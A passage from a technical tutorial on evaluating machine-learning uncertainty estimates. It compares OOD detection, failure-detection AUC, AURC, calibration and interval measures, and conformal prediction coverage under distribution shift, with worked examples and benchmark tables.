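An evaluator who had left out only hospital A would have reported that the estimate flags 75% of errors. The combined figure for all five hospitals, 53%, also hides the failure at hospital D. The separate results show that the estimate works at the other four, so the evaluator can look for what is different about D. Five hospitals is still a small sample, and the estimate could do as badly at a sixth as it did at D, or worse.

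Rotation can only test differences that exist in the data. If all five hospitals use the same make of scanner, none of the five rounds includes another make, and adding rounds or patients from these hospitals would not change that. Each round also tests a model trained without one hospital, but the developer will probably train the final model on all five. That model needs its own threshold, based on ID patients it has not trained on.

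Developers can also tune on the OOD test data by reusing the rotation. This happens if they change the uncertainty estimate after seeing it fail at hospital D, then report the improved results from the same five rounds. They can avoid this by tuning within each round on only the four remaining hospitals, leaving out each of these in turn, but this requires training many more models. They can train fewer models by using all five hospitals for development and reserving a sixth, preferably with another make of scanner, for a single test at the end.

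## Scoring uncertainty on both sets

After running the finished model on both test sets, the evaluator has an uncertainty value for every input and knows which set each input came from. If the correct answers are available, the evaluator also knows which predictions were wrong. Some measures compare the uncertainty with the set and others compare it with the errors, so the uncertainty estimate that scores best on one kind of measure can differ from the one that scores best on the other.

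### Ten inputs and two rankings

Suppose a classifier gets one of six ID inputs wrong and two of four OOD inputs wrong. Two uncertainty scores, A and B, rank the ten inputs like this:

| Rank (1 = most uncertain) | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OOD, right | ID, wrong |
| 2 | OOD, right | OOD, wrong |
| 3 | OOD, wrong | OOD, wrong |
| 4 | OOD, wrong | ID, right |
| 5 to 8 | ID, right | ID, right |
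| 9 | ID, right | OOD, right |
| 10 | ID, wrong | OOD, right |

The AUC, which many papers write as AUROC, compares every positive case with every negative case. If there are $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative cases and $u$ is the uncertainty, then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{pos}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{neg}}\Big[\mathbf{1}(u_i>u_j)+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}(u_i=u_j)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

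For OOD detection, the OOD inputs are the positive cases. Pairing each of the four OOD inputs with each of the six ID inputs gives $4 \times 6 = 24$ pairs. Score A ranks the OOD input higher in all 24, so its AUC is 1.00. With score B, two of the OOD inputs rank above five ID inputs each and the other two rank above none, so the AUC is $10/24 \approx 0.42$.

For failure detection, the wrong predictions are the positive cases, whichever set they come from. Pairing each of the three wrong predictions with each of the seven correct ones gives $3 \times 7 = 21$ pairs. Score A ranks each of the two wrong OOD inputs above five correct predictions and the wrong ID input above none, so its AUC is $10/21 = 0.48$. Score B has an AUC of 1.00.

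Score A is a perfect OOD detector, but a patient would be safer with score B. Suppose a doctor has time to review four of the ten cases. With score A, the doctor reviews all four OOD inputs, two of them unnecessarily, and misses the ID error. With score B, the doctor reviews all three errors and one correct prediction, and the other six predictions are all correct.

### Errors among the answered inputs

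The AUC for failure detection does not show how many errors a user would face. The risk-coverage curve does. The evaluator sorts the inputs from least to most uncertain, lets the model answer the first $k$ and has it abstain on the rest. "Coverage" here means $k/n$, the share of inputs the model answers, and has nothing to do with interval coverage. Risk is the error rate among the answered inputs. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all values of $k$:

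$$\text{Risk}(k)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i, \qquad \text{AURC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\text{Risk}(k),$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. A lower AURC is better.

| Inputs answered | Risk, score A | Risk, score B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 of 10 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 of 10 | 25% | 0% |
| 6 of 10 | 17% | 0% |
| 8 of 10 | 38% | 13% |
| 10 of 10 | 30% | 30% |
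| AURC | 0.37 | 0.06 |

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend AURC as the main measure for any method meant to catch a classifier's errors. They join the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives somewhat different values with so few inputs.

Score B puts all three of the classifier's errors at the top, so its AURC of 0.06 is the lowest any ranking could get in this example. Excess AURC subtracts this minimum, leaving 0.31 for A and 0 for B. It measures only the ranking, whereas AURC also reflects the classifier's accuracy.

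AURC gives equal weight to every share of inputs the model might answer, including shares that no user would choose. More than a quarter of score A's AURC comes from the case where the model answers only one input in ten. Jaeger and colleagues accept that a single point or a limited stretch of the curve is more informative for some uses.

Rounding can also distort these measures. A computer may store many very confident predictions as exactly 1, which loses their order. For one image classifier, Jaeger and colleagues measured a failure-detection AUC of 0.86 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers.

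### Calibration error

To calculate expected calibration error, the evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big| .$$

For example, suppose a model makes 100 predictions. For 80 of them, the average confidence is 95% and 90% are right. For the other 20, the average confidence is 65% and 45% are right. The error is $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.08$.

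Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, point out that binning biases the estimate because it replaces the different values in a bin with their average. They also call calibration of the chosen class's probability the weakest form. A doctor who wants to know the probability of the second most likely disease needs all the class probabilities to be calibrated.

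Good calibration and good ranking are independent. A model that gave 60% confidence to every right prediction and 50% to every wrong one would rank them perfectly, but its confidence would be far too low for the right predictions and far too high for the wrong ones. Jaeger and colleagues argue that ranking is enough when users only need to filter out doubtful predictions, since they can choose the cut-off from validation data. Calibration matters when people read the confidence as a probability.

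### Intervals and the Winkler score

For a model that predicts quantities, let $[l_i, u_i]$ be the interval for input $i$ and $y_i$ the true value. Interval coverage and average width are

$$\text{coverage}=\frac1n\sum_i \mathbf{1}(l_i\le y_i\le u_i),\qquad \text{width}=\frac1n\sum_i (u_i-l_i).$$

The evaluator has to consider coverage and interval width together, because infinitely wide intervals always cover the true value. Lawal and colleagues divide the width by the range of values in the whole dataset to compare datasets with different units. One of their methods can abstain by returning an infinite interval. They calculate its coverage only over the inputs it answers, and also report the share of inputs on which it abstains.

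The Winkler score combines width and misses in one number. For intervals that should miss a fraction $\alpha$ of true values, the score for one input is

$$W_i=(u_i-l_i)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l_i-y_i)\,\mathbf{1}(y_i<l_i)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y_i-u_i)\,\mathbf{1}(y_i>u_i).$$

Each interval's score starts with its width. If the true value falls outside the interval, the evaluator adds $2/\alpha$ times its distance from the nearer end, which is 40 times the distance for a 95% interval. The evaluator then averages the scores, and lower is better.

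In the power-plant example, one model kept an interval of about ±2 megawatts on a day at 40 °C and the other widened its interval to ±11.8. If the prediction is wrong by 8 megawatts, the narrow interval scores $3.9 + 40 \times 6.04 = 245.5$ and the wide one scores 23.5. If the prediction is wrong by 1 megawatt, the narrow interval scores 3.9 and the wide one still scores 23.5. Over many such days, the narrow intervals would have the better average score only if the 8-megawatt errors occurred on fewer than about 8% of those days.

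### Which measures need correct answers

| Measure | What it measures | Correct answers for OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, OOD against ID | Whether unexpected inputs get higher uncertainty | Not needed |
| AUC, wrong against right | Whether wrong predictions get higher uncertainty | Needed |
| AURC | The error rate among answered inputs as the model abstains more often | Needed |
| Expected calibration error | The gap between stated confidence and accuracy | Needed |
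| Interval coverage | The share of true values inside the intervals | Needed |
| Interval width | How precise the intervals are | Not needed |
| Winkler score | The combined cost of width and misses | Needed |

OOD detection is the easier test to run because it doesn't require experts to label scans from another hospital. When the shift consists of new classes, the evaluator needs no labels, because every prediction of a known class is wrong.

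### The argument for scoring actual errors

Papers on OOD detection often begin with the danger of classifiers failing silently. Jaeger and colleagues object that these papers then test whether a method recognises a shift in the data, and that passing this test does not show that the method catches errors. They describe three pitfalls in how researchers evaluate uncertainty.

Researchers in four largely separate fields study how to detect errors, but they use different measures and compare against different rival methods. Because some of the measures apply only to certain methods, few studies compare all the methods.

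The AUC for failure detection also has a flaw when the uncertainty method changes the classifier, as dropout or a new loss function does. Each method then produces different errors, and a method can score well by causing errors that are easy to detect. In the ten-input example, the classifier makes three errors, and score B ranks them first, second and third. A better classifier that made only one error would get a lower AUC if its uncertainty score ranked that error second.

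| | Failure-detection AUC | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Three errors, ranked 1 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| One error, ranked 2 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

The AUC favours the classifier with three errors, even though the better classifier never leaves more errors unreviewed than the other, however many inputs the model answers. Jaeger and colleagues therefore choose AURC as their single measure, because it applies to every method and takes the classifier's accuracy into account.

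Current tests cover too few sources of failure. OOD detection papers test almost only new-class shift, while the other fields mostly test on ID data. Both leave out changes such as a new scanner, a blurred image or an unfamiliar breed of a known animal, where a right answer exists but the model may miss it. Jaeger and colleagues want tests to include a variety of these shifts. When they ran such tests, no published method consistently beat the plain class probability.

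The label in an OOD detection test ignores the model's errors, so a method gets credit for low uncertainty on any ID input, even one that the model gets wrong. Score A's perfect 1.00 depended partly on giving the ID error the lowest uncertainty of all. The label is also subjective for covariate shift, because people can disagree about how blurred an image must be to count as OOD. There is less room to dispute whether a prediction is wrong, so Jaeger and colleagues want evaluators to use the classifier's errors as the label whenever there is a classifier.

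Under the rule proposed for new-class shift, the evaluator counts every OOD input as a failure, removes the ID inputs that the model got wrong, and computes AURC on the rest. Counting the ID errors as failures would make the score less specific to new classes, and counting them as successes would reward silent failures. The classifier's accuracy still affects the result, because when it makes more ID errors, more ID inputs are removed and the OOD failures make up a larger share of what remains.

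This rule can reverse a comparison, so the better score for a new scanner may be the worse one for a new disease. If the four OOD inputs in the example all belonged to new classes, all four predictions would be wrong, and removing the ID error would leave four failures and five correct predictions. Score A would rank all the failures first and get a failure-detection AUC of 1.00. Score B would rank two failures first and two last, and get 0.50.

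The rule also removes all information about ID errors, so the evaluator needs a separate result for those.

### Two different kinds of doubt

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make another criticism of OOD detection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They accept that a user may want to know whether an input comes from a different source, but argue that a classifier's uncertainty is the wrong tool for finding out, because it measures doubt about which known class fits best. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label a picture of an aeroplane as one or the other if the picture happens to contain a feature that separates them.

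They tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its images contain objects from several classes, and the classifiers were much more uncertain about these than about other ID images. Using uncertainty to distinguish these images from images of unknown classes gave an AUC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models and several OOD datasets, thresholds that accepted 95% of the ID images also accepted more than 60% of the OOD images on average.

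Methods that use the distance between features have a related problem. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the unexpected inputs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUC of only 0.54, because training did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats.

If the aim is to catch errors, not all of these results are defects. High uncertainty about a photograph with several objects is reasonable because the model may well name the wrong one.

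The same applies to a test with text, in which Li and colleagues used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The threshold that accepted 95% of ID examples as ID also accepted more than 95% of the examples from another dataset, SNLI. But the task and the three possible answers are the same in SNLI. The model's low uncertainty was justified where its answers were right, and OOD detection scores cannot distinguish those cases from silent failures.

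Li and colleagues also found that training for OOD detection can cause errors. They trained one network normally and another with outlier exposure, which improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images of known classes. A hospital that wants correct diagnoses from a new scanner would have chosen the worse model if it had compared only their OOD detection scores.

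For covariate shift, Li and colleagues therefore nearly agree with Jaeger and colleagues that a right answer is usually worth more than a flag. They disagree about new classes. Jaeger and colleagues still score classifiers on them, while Li and colleagues think a classifier trained only on the known classes often has no basis for recognising a new one.

### Right answers that are only luck

A defender of OOD detection can reply that a correct answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck. A two-class model that guesses at random is right about half the time, and scoring its uncertainty against its actual errors would count low uncertainty on those correct guesses as a success.

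This kind of luck has little effect on the evaluation when there are enough inputs. A model that guesses confidently on 200 unfamiliar scans will make about 100 confident errors, which will worsen its score on every error-based measure. With only four scans, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all the guesses are right and the model looks reliable.

A shortcut that happens to work throughout the test set is harder to deal with. If all the rulers in Anthony and Kamnitsas's skin images had appeared with the same diagnosis, even 10,000 such images would not have revealed that the networks relied on the rulers, but the edited images would have. An OOD detector might have flagged the rulers, but it would also have flagged harmless rulers.

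Defenders can also point out that the model has no correct answer to give for inputs from new classes. Jaeger and colleagues handle this by counting every prediction on such inputs as a failure. A test set from another hospital may contain both new and known diseases. The evaluator can then count every prediction on a new disease as a failure and check the others against the correct diagnosis.

### Measures and decisions

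Counting errors treats them all as equally serious. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, examine whether common measures put models in the same order as their usefulness for decisions. For a choice between treating and not treating a patient, the best policy is to treat when the probability of disease exceeds

$$c=\frac{C_{\text{FP}}}{C_{\text{FP}}+C_{\text{FN}}},$$

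where $C_{\text{FP}}$ is the cost of a needless treatment and $C_{\text{FN}}$ the cost of a missed disease. If missing the disease is nine times as costly, $c$ is 0.1.

They call a measure decision-aligned if, for some weighting of the possible costs, it always ranks models by their average usefulness. Accuracy meets this definition, but only under the assumption that both errors cost the same. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, weights every value of $c$ equally.

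Expected calibration error, error-detection scores and the area under the retention curve, which summarises errors on the predictions a user keeps, fail for every weighting. They compare inputs with one another or group them into bins, so the effect of one patient's prediction on the score depends on the other patients, even though the benefit of treating that patient correctly does not.

A measure that fails this test ranks some pairs of models wrongly but can still be useful. Schneider and colleagues recommend averaging usefulness over the costs users are likely to face. An evaluator who knows the costs can skip the general measures. If a review costs 1 unit and a missed error costs 20, sending four of the ten inputs for review costs 24 units with score A and 4 with score B.

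### What one test set cannot separate

The measures so far score total uncertainty, but developers often want to know whether the epistemic part is right, since this part should grow on unfamiliar inputs. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, argue that a single test set cannot show this. If $f$ is the true function and $\hat f$ the model's version of it, each observed error has two parts:

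$$y-\hat f(x)=\underbrace{y-f(x)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{f(x)-\hat f(x)}_{\text{model error}} .$$

The evaluator observes only the sum of the model error and the noise. If a method underestimates the model error and overestimates the noise, its intervals can still have the right coverage.

Sluijterman and colleagues showed this with a known curve and 250 noisy training points, few of which lay near the middle of the range. They compared Monte Carlo dropout with the bootstrap, which trains several networks on random resamples of the data. The 80% prediction intervals covered 83.1% of test points with dropout and 86.8% with the bootstrap, so dropout looked slightly better. But in the middle, where data were sparse, dropout's estimate of model error shrank while the bootstrap's grew, which is more suitable behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

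A larger test set would not solve this, because model errors on different inputs are related. For example, a model might fit a straight line $y = ax$ and give a 95% interval for the slope $a$. If the true slope is 2 and the interval is 1.95 to 2.25, the interval for $ax$ contains the true line at every $x$. If the interval is 2.05 to 2.35, it misses the true line at every $x$ except 0. Coverage at nonzero $x$ is therefore either 100% or 0%, even if the method is perfectly calibrated. Similarly, one badly estimated weight can cause errors on a thousand OOD inputs at once. Repeating the training on different samples shows whether this is likely.

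Sluijterman and colleagues propose simulation instead:

1. Take the inputs of a real dataset and divide them into training and test inputs.
2. Fit one model to the real outcomes and another to its squared errors. Treat them as the true function and the true noise variance.
3. Generate new outcomes from these, train the model under test and record its intervals.
4. Repeat step 3 about 100 times.
5. For each test input, count how often the interval for the function contains the true value.

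In a simulation based on Boston house prices, the 80% prediction intervals had roughly the right coverage in most repetitions, but they were consistently too wide or too narrow for almost every individual house.

For unexpected inputs, the result depends on the function the evaluator assumes. Sluijterman and colleagues used random forests as the true function. A random forest predicts a constant beyond the range of its training data, whereas a real power plant's output may keep falling as the air gets hotter. They also reused the original inputs because realistic new combinations are hard to generate. Simulation can show that a method's estimate of its own model error is wrong, but it cannot replace labelled OOD data. Sluijterman and colleagues acknowledge that someone interested only in performance on one dataset may not need to separate the two parts.

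Jürgens and colleagues note that researchers have no true value to compare estimates of epistemic uncertainty with, so they often judge the estimates by how well they detect OOD inputs. Li and colleagues dispute this approach. They argue that with unlimited ID data, no uncertainty about a model's weights would remain and its epistemic uncertainty would vanish, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. When they estimated the uncertainty of a network's last layer, more training data made OOD detection worse.

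De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023) take the opposite view in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*. They argue that some uncertainty should remain even with infinite data, because many networks can agree everywhere in the training domain and still differ outside it. The two positions may apply to different models. Enough data can determine the weights of a single linear layer, but a large flexible network usually has many weight settings that fit the data equally well.

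### Rank correlation depends on the test inputs

For predicted quantities, evaluators often calculate the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error. Lawal and colleagues use it to diagnose poor coverage. If coverage is low but wider intervals go with larger errors, the method ranks its errors correctly, and rescaling the intervals might fix the coverage. Rescaling will not help if the correlation is low.

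Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023, *Journal of Cheminformatics*) show in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, a study of chemical predictions, that the correlation also depends on the test set. An input with a large standard deviation can still have a small error by chance, so even correct uncertainties do not rank the errors perfectly. When they drew errors at random from normal distributions and used the true standard deviations as the uncertainties, the correlation was 0.55 over a wide range of standard deviations, but 0.31 when they used only inputs with standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.5.

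Failure detection in classification has the same problem. If a model's uncertainty estimate is its exact chance of being wrong on each input, and that chance is 10% for half the inputs and 20% for the rest, its failure-detection AUC is only 0.60. With chances of 1% and 60%, the AUC is 0.85. Adding very unfamiliar inputs to a test set can therefore raise the score without improving the estimate.

Rasmussen and colleagues recommend comparing the observed correlation with the one expected if the uncertainties were correct. To estimate the expected correlation, the evaluator draws random errors from the model's stated uncertainties, calculates the correlation and repeats this about 1,000 times. They tried this with nine random forests that predicted how strongly molecules prefer fat to water. Correct uncertainties would have given correlations of only 0.18 to 0.21, so the observed values of 0.10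 to 0.14 were less poor than they look.

They prefer a check that does not rank individual errors. The evaluator groups predictions with similar uncertainty and compares each group's root-mean-square error with its stated standard deviation. If the uncertainties are right, the two match in every group.

### Separate and pooled results

An evaluator should report results for the ID set, the OOD set and both together, because a problem can show up in one result but not another. Score A's failure-detection AUC on the pooled sets is 0.48, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. But within each set, Score A assigns higher uncertainty to every correct prediction than to every wrong one, so its AUC on each set alone is 0.

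A pooled result can also look too good. Consider 1,000 ID inputs with 50 errors and 1,000 OOD inputs with 400 errors, and these two scores:

| Score | AUC, ID only | AUC, OOD only | AUC, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same low value for every ID input, same high value for every OOD input | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Perfect ranking within each set, but all OOD values below all ID values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

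The score in the top row does not help identify which predictions in a set are wrong. It gets 0.75 only because errors are more common in the OOD set. The score in the bottom row looks perfect on each set, but a threshold that separates right from wrong ID predictions would flag none of the 400 OOD errors. Only the pooled result shows that the uncertainty values are not comparable between the sets.

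Calibration errors can cancel in a pooled result. If a model gives 80% confidence to every prediction and is right on 90% of ID inputs and 70% of OOD inputs, its calibration error is 0.10 on each set. With equal numbers of inputs, the pooled error is 0. Rasmussen and colleagues produced the same effect within one dataset by making errors 25% too large where the stated uncertainty was low and 20% too small where it was high. Each half was visibly miscalibrated, but the combined calibration was close to perfect.

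The pooled result depends on the mix of inputs, so evaluators should state the mix they chose. The score in the top row of the table gets 0.75 when half the inputs are OOD. If only 1% are OOD and the error rates stay the same, it gets 0.53. If evaluators can estimate how often unexpected inputs occur in use, they can weight the two sets accordingly. Otherwise, they can show the pooled result for several mixes.

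## Why estimates that pass on expected inputs fail on unexpected ones

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods for making 95% prediction intervals and reported coverage separately for expected and unexpected inputs. On new data from the source, most methods covered close to 95% of the true values. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always give a finite interval covered only 40% to 75% on average.

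### Twelve methods under increasing shift

The methods belong to five families:

- **Bayesian methods.** A Gaussian process gives a mean and a variance for every input, based on how far it is from the training data. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for each of its weights, and Monte Carlo dropout approximates this.
- **Ensembles.** The benchmark includes a deep ensemble of five networks.
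- **Distributional methods.** NGBoost uses decision trees to predict a mean and a noise level.
- **Quantile methods.** These predict the two ends of the interval directly. A quantile random forest and LightGBM do so with decision trees, and a third method uses a neural network.
- **Conformal methods.** These take the output of another model and adjust the intervals using held-out source data.

The researchers ran every method with five random seeds on each of the seven engineering datasets. The table gives average coverage. The worst group is the part of the test set with the lowest coverage, such as the oldest concrete. Width is expressed as a multiple of the range of values in the dataset.

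| Method | Expected inputs | Soft shift | Worst group, soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Quantile random forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
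| LightGBM quantile | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Quantile neural network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformalised quantile regression | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88%, on the few inputs it answered | 0.36 |

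On expected inputs, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of true values on every dataset, and the Bayesian neural network, dropout and the deep ensemble covered at least 92%. LightGBM's intervals were too narrow even on expected inputs. Ordinary cross-validation would have revealed that problem, but not the drop in split conformal prediction's coverage from 96% to 48% on unexpected inputs.

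Results varied greatly between datasets. Under hard shift, the conformal Gaussian process covered every true value for concrete but only 32% for yacht hulls. Average coverage for the 11 methods was 46% on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 81% on the two with conditional shift. No method had the best Winkler score on more than two datasets, so the benchmark does not identify a generally safest method. But with only seven datasets, it could have missed a real difference between methods.

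Coverage fell most where predictions got much worse. Across the 77 combinations of method and dataset, the growth in prediction error and the loss of coverage had a Spearman correlation of 0.74. Most of the failures therefore came from intervals that did not widen enough as errors grew.

*SteelAgent* (2026) shows the same pattern for steel. It used conformalised quantile regression to make 90% intervals for tensile strength. Coverage ranged from 91.0% to 37.6% depending on the held-out data, and was lowest when the researchers held out everything from one source. The average width stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals, so the intervals hardly widened when coverage fell.

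### Failures hidden by averages

Under soft shift, where the source and target data overlap, average coverage fell only modestly. But for ten of the 12 methods, coverage in the worst group was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average. The deep ensemble, for example, covered 91% of true values overall and 81% in its worst group. The other two methods, the conformal Gaussian process and the weighted method, kept the gap to about 4 points. For concrete, yacht hulls and the ship's turbine, the groups were bands of the variable that shifted, so comparing them shows how coverage changed towards the least familiar inputs.

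A failure can last for months, as it did with the air-quality sensor. Lawal and colleagues trained models on data from before December 2004 and calculated their coverage for each following month. On held-out hours from the training period, coverage was between 93% and 97%. From December to March, it was 69% to 74% for the Gaussian process, 77% to 84% for the deep ensemble and 86% to 93% for conformalised quantile regression. Coverage dropped as soon as the models were in use, so validation on the earlier months could not have warned of this. These monthly values come from a single run, though the averages over five runs were similar.

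### What the conformal guarantee requires

The conformal methods did well on expected inputs because they have a mathematical guarantee there. With $n$ calibration examples, split conformal prediction extends each interval on either side of the prediction by the $k$-th smallest calibration error, where $k$ is $0.95(n+1)$ rounded up. If the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, its error is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. Therefore

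$$P(\text{new error} \le k\text{-th smallest calibration error}) \ge \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 0.95 .$$

With 99 calibration examples, $k$ is 95 and the probability is at least 95 in 100. The argument requires no assumptions about the model, so it also holds for a bad model, though the intervals will be wide.

Two of the other methods measure errors differently so that their intervals can vary in width. Conformalised quantile regression starts with a predicted lower end $l(x)$ and upper end $u(x)$, and uses the score

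$$s = \max\{\,l(x)-y,\; y-u(x)\,\},$$

which is positive when the true value $y$ falls outside. The conformal Gaussian process divides each error by the standard deviation that the Gaussian process gives for that input.

The guarantee holds on average over inputs and calibration samples. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that such coverage does not have to hold at every input or for any one calibration sample. A group of unusual inputs can therefore have poor coverage even without a shift.

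When an input is unexpected, its error is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking of calibration errors. If every unexpected input produces a larger error than any in the calibration set, coverage is zero. This happened with the decision-tree methods on the yacht data.

### Decision trees repeat the last value they learned

A decision tree splits an input's range at a series of points and predicts one value for everything beyond the last point. The prediction and its interval therefore stay the same however far the input moves past the training range.

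In the building dataset, the models trained on designs with up to 25% glazing and predicted the heating load at 40%. The average load at 40% was 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre. The quantile random forest and conformalised quantile regression both predicted 22.8, the value they had learned for 25% glazing. These predictions were about 10% too low, but the intervals were too narrow to cover the error. Coverage was between 2% and 4% for all five tree-based methods that always give an estimate. On the yacht data, where resistance rises steeply with speed, their coverage was 0%. Conformal calibration could not correct this, because it measured errors within the training range, where the trees predicted well.

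The three methods with the smallest average prediction errors under hard shift were all tree-based, but their intervals contained only 40% to 55% of the true values. Comparing methods only by prediction accuracy would therefore have favoured some of the least reliable intervals.

### The kernel controls how fast a Gaussian process widens

A Gaussian process assumes that outputs at nearby inputs are correlated, and its kernel specifies how fast the correlation fades with distance. Suppose the model has one noise-free training point and a standard deviation of $s$ before training. At a distance $d$ from that point, with correlation $\rho(d)$, the standard deviation is

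$$s\sqrt{1-\rho(d)^2}, \qquad \text{for example with } \rho(d)=e^{-d^2/2\ell^2} .$$

The length-scale $\ell$ sets how far the correlation reaches. One unit away from the training point, the standard deviation is $0.80s$ if $\ell=1$ and $0.10s$ if $\ell=10$. Training data give some evidence about $\ell$ in the region they cover, but cannot show whether the function stays equally smooth outside it.

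This widening gave the two Gaussian process methods the highest hard-shift coverage of the methods that always answer, but also the widest intervals. With one kernel, the intervals for the ship's turbine were too wide to be useful. On the building data, a different kernel raised the ordinary Gaussian process's coverage from 8% to 48%. But on the air-quality data, the Gaussian process methods had the lowest coverage of all, at 71% to 72%. The winter readings mostly stayed within the training range, so distance from the training data was a poor indicator of the change.

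How well a Gaussian process detects unexpected inputs also depends on its kernel. Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a neural network that replaces part of a computationally intensive fluid simulation. They chose the kernel and length-scale that best separated the expected flows from the unexpected ones, and the Gaussian process then detected the unexpected flows well. A developer without examples of the unexpected flows could not have tuned it this way. The tuned Gaussian process also gave higher uncertainty to an orderly flow between two plates than to random noise, because the plate flow was further from the training data in the network's internal features.

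### Ensembles rank errors well but understate their size

Most neural networks in the benchmark use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Such a network consists of linear pieces, so its output follows a straight line far enough beyond the training data. If two members of an ensemble have slopes of 2.0 and 2.2, their predictions move apart by 0.2 for every unit of distance. Their disagreement therefore tends to grow with their errors. However, if the true curve bends upwards, both lines fall below it, and their disagreement does not measure the error they share.

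The benchmark results fit this explanation. Under hard shift, the median Spearman correlation across datasets between interval width and error size was 0.65 for the deep ensemble, about 0.22 for the tree-based quantile methods, and roughly zero for split conformal prediction. Yet the ensemble's intervals contained only 60% of true values. If the errors were normally distributed and the ensemble understated all its standard deviations by the same factor, that factor would be about 2.3.

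Because the ranking is good, rescaling the intervals could restore coverage. But finding the right scaling factor requires correct answers for the target data, and Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor fitted to source data would work.

Caldeira and Nord (2020) had already found the same shortfall in *Deeply Uncertain*, where they trained networks to estimate gravitational acceleration from 13 simulated measurements of a pendulum. The training data covered accelerations from 5 to 15 metres per second squared and pendulum arms from 0.2 to 0.8 metres long. They tested a Bayesian neural network, a form of dropout and a deep ensemble outside these ranges. None increased its uncertainty enough, and dropout did worst.

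Caldeira and Nord also found that when the noise in the training measurements varied only between 1% and 5%, all three methods gave every input about the same relative uncertainty, regardless of how noisy its measurements were. They warn that a model like this can still look very good on a calibration plot, so a test on expected inputs can miss the problem.

### Weighted conformal prediction mostly abstained

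Weighted conformal prediction adapts the guarantee to covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input. The weight $w_i$ of each example is its density ratio, the same quantity as in weighted cross-validation. With $w_{\text{new}}$ as the weight of the new input, each calibration example gets a share

$$p_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j + w_{\text{new}}} .$$

The method adds up the shares of the calibration examples, starting with the smallest error, until the total reaches 95%. It then extends the interval by the last error it counted. If the new input's own share is above 5%, the calibration examples cannot reach that total, so the interval is infinite, which means the method abstains. With 100 calibration examples of weight 1, a new input of weight 3 has a share of 3% and gets a finite interval, but a new input of weight 10 has a share of 9%, so the method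 abstains.

The table gives the results for weighted conformalised quantile regression under both shifts. Coverage refers only to the inputs it answered.

| Dataset | Effective sample, soft | Abstained, soft | Coverage, soft | Effective sample, hard | Abstained, hard | Coverage, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 95% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Building heating | 12 | 54% | 94% | 47 | 100% | none answered |
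| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 97% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht hulls | 7 | 76% | 90% | 10 | 100% | none answered |
| Ship's turbine | 130 | 0% | 94% | 86 | 100% | none answered |
| Jet engines | 203 | 1% | 96% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Air-quality sensor | 125 | 0% | 97% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

Under soft shift, the method abstained often when the effective sample was small and almost never when it was above 120. Poor weight estimates could also have caused these abstentions. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) reports that estimated weights can vary greatly between samples when the ratio has no upper limit. To check, Lawal and colleagues used the exact weights, which they knew for six of the datasets. The method abstained on 28% of inputs with exact weights and 26% with estimated weights, so the main cause was the shortage of relevant examples.

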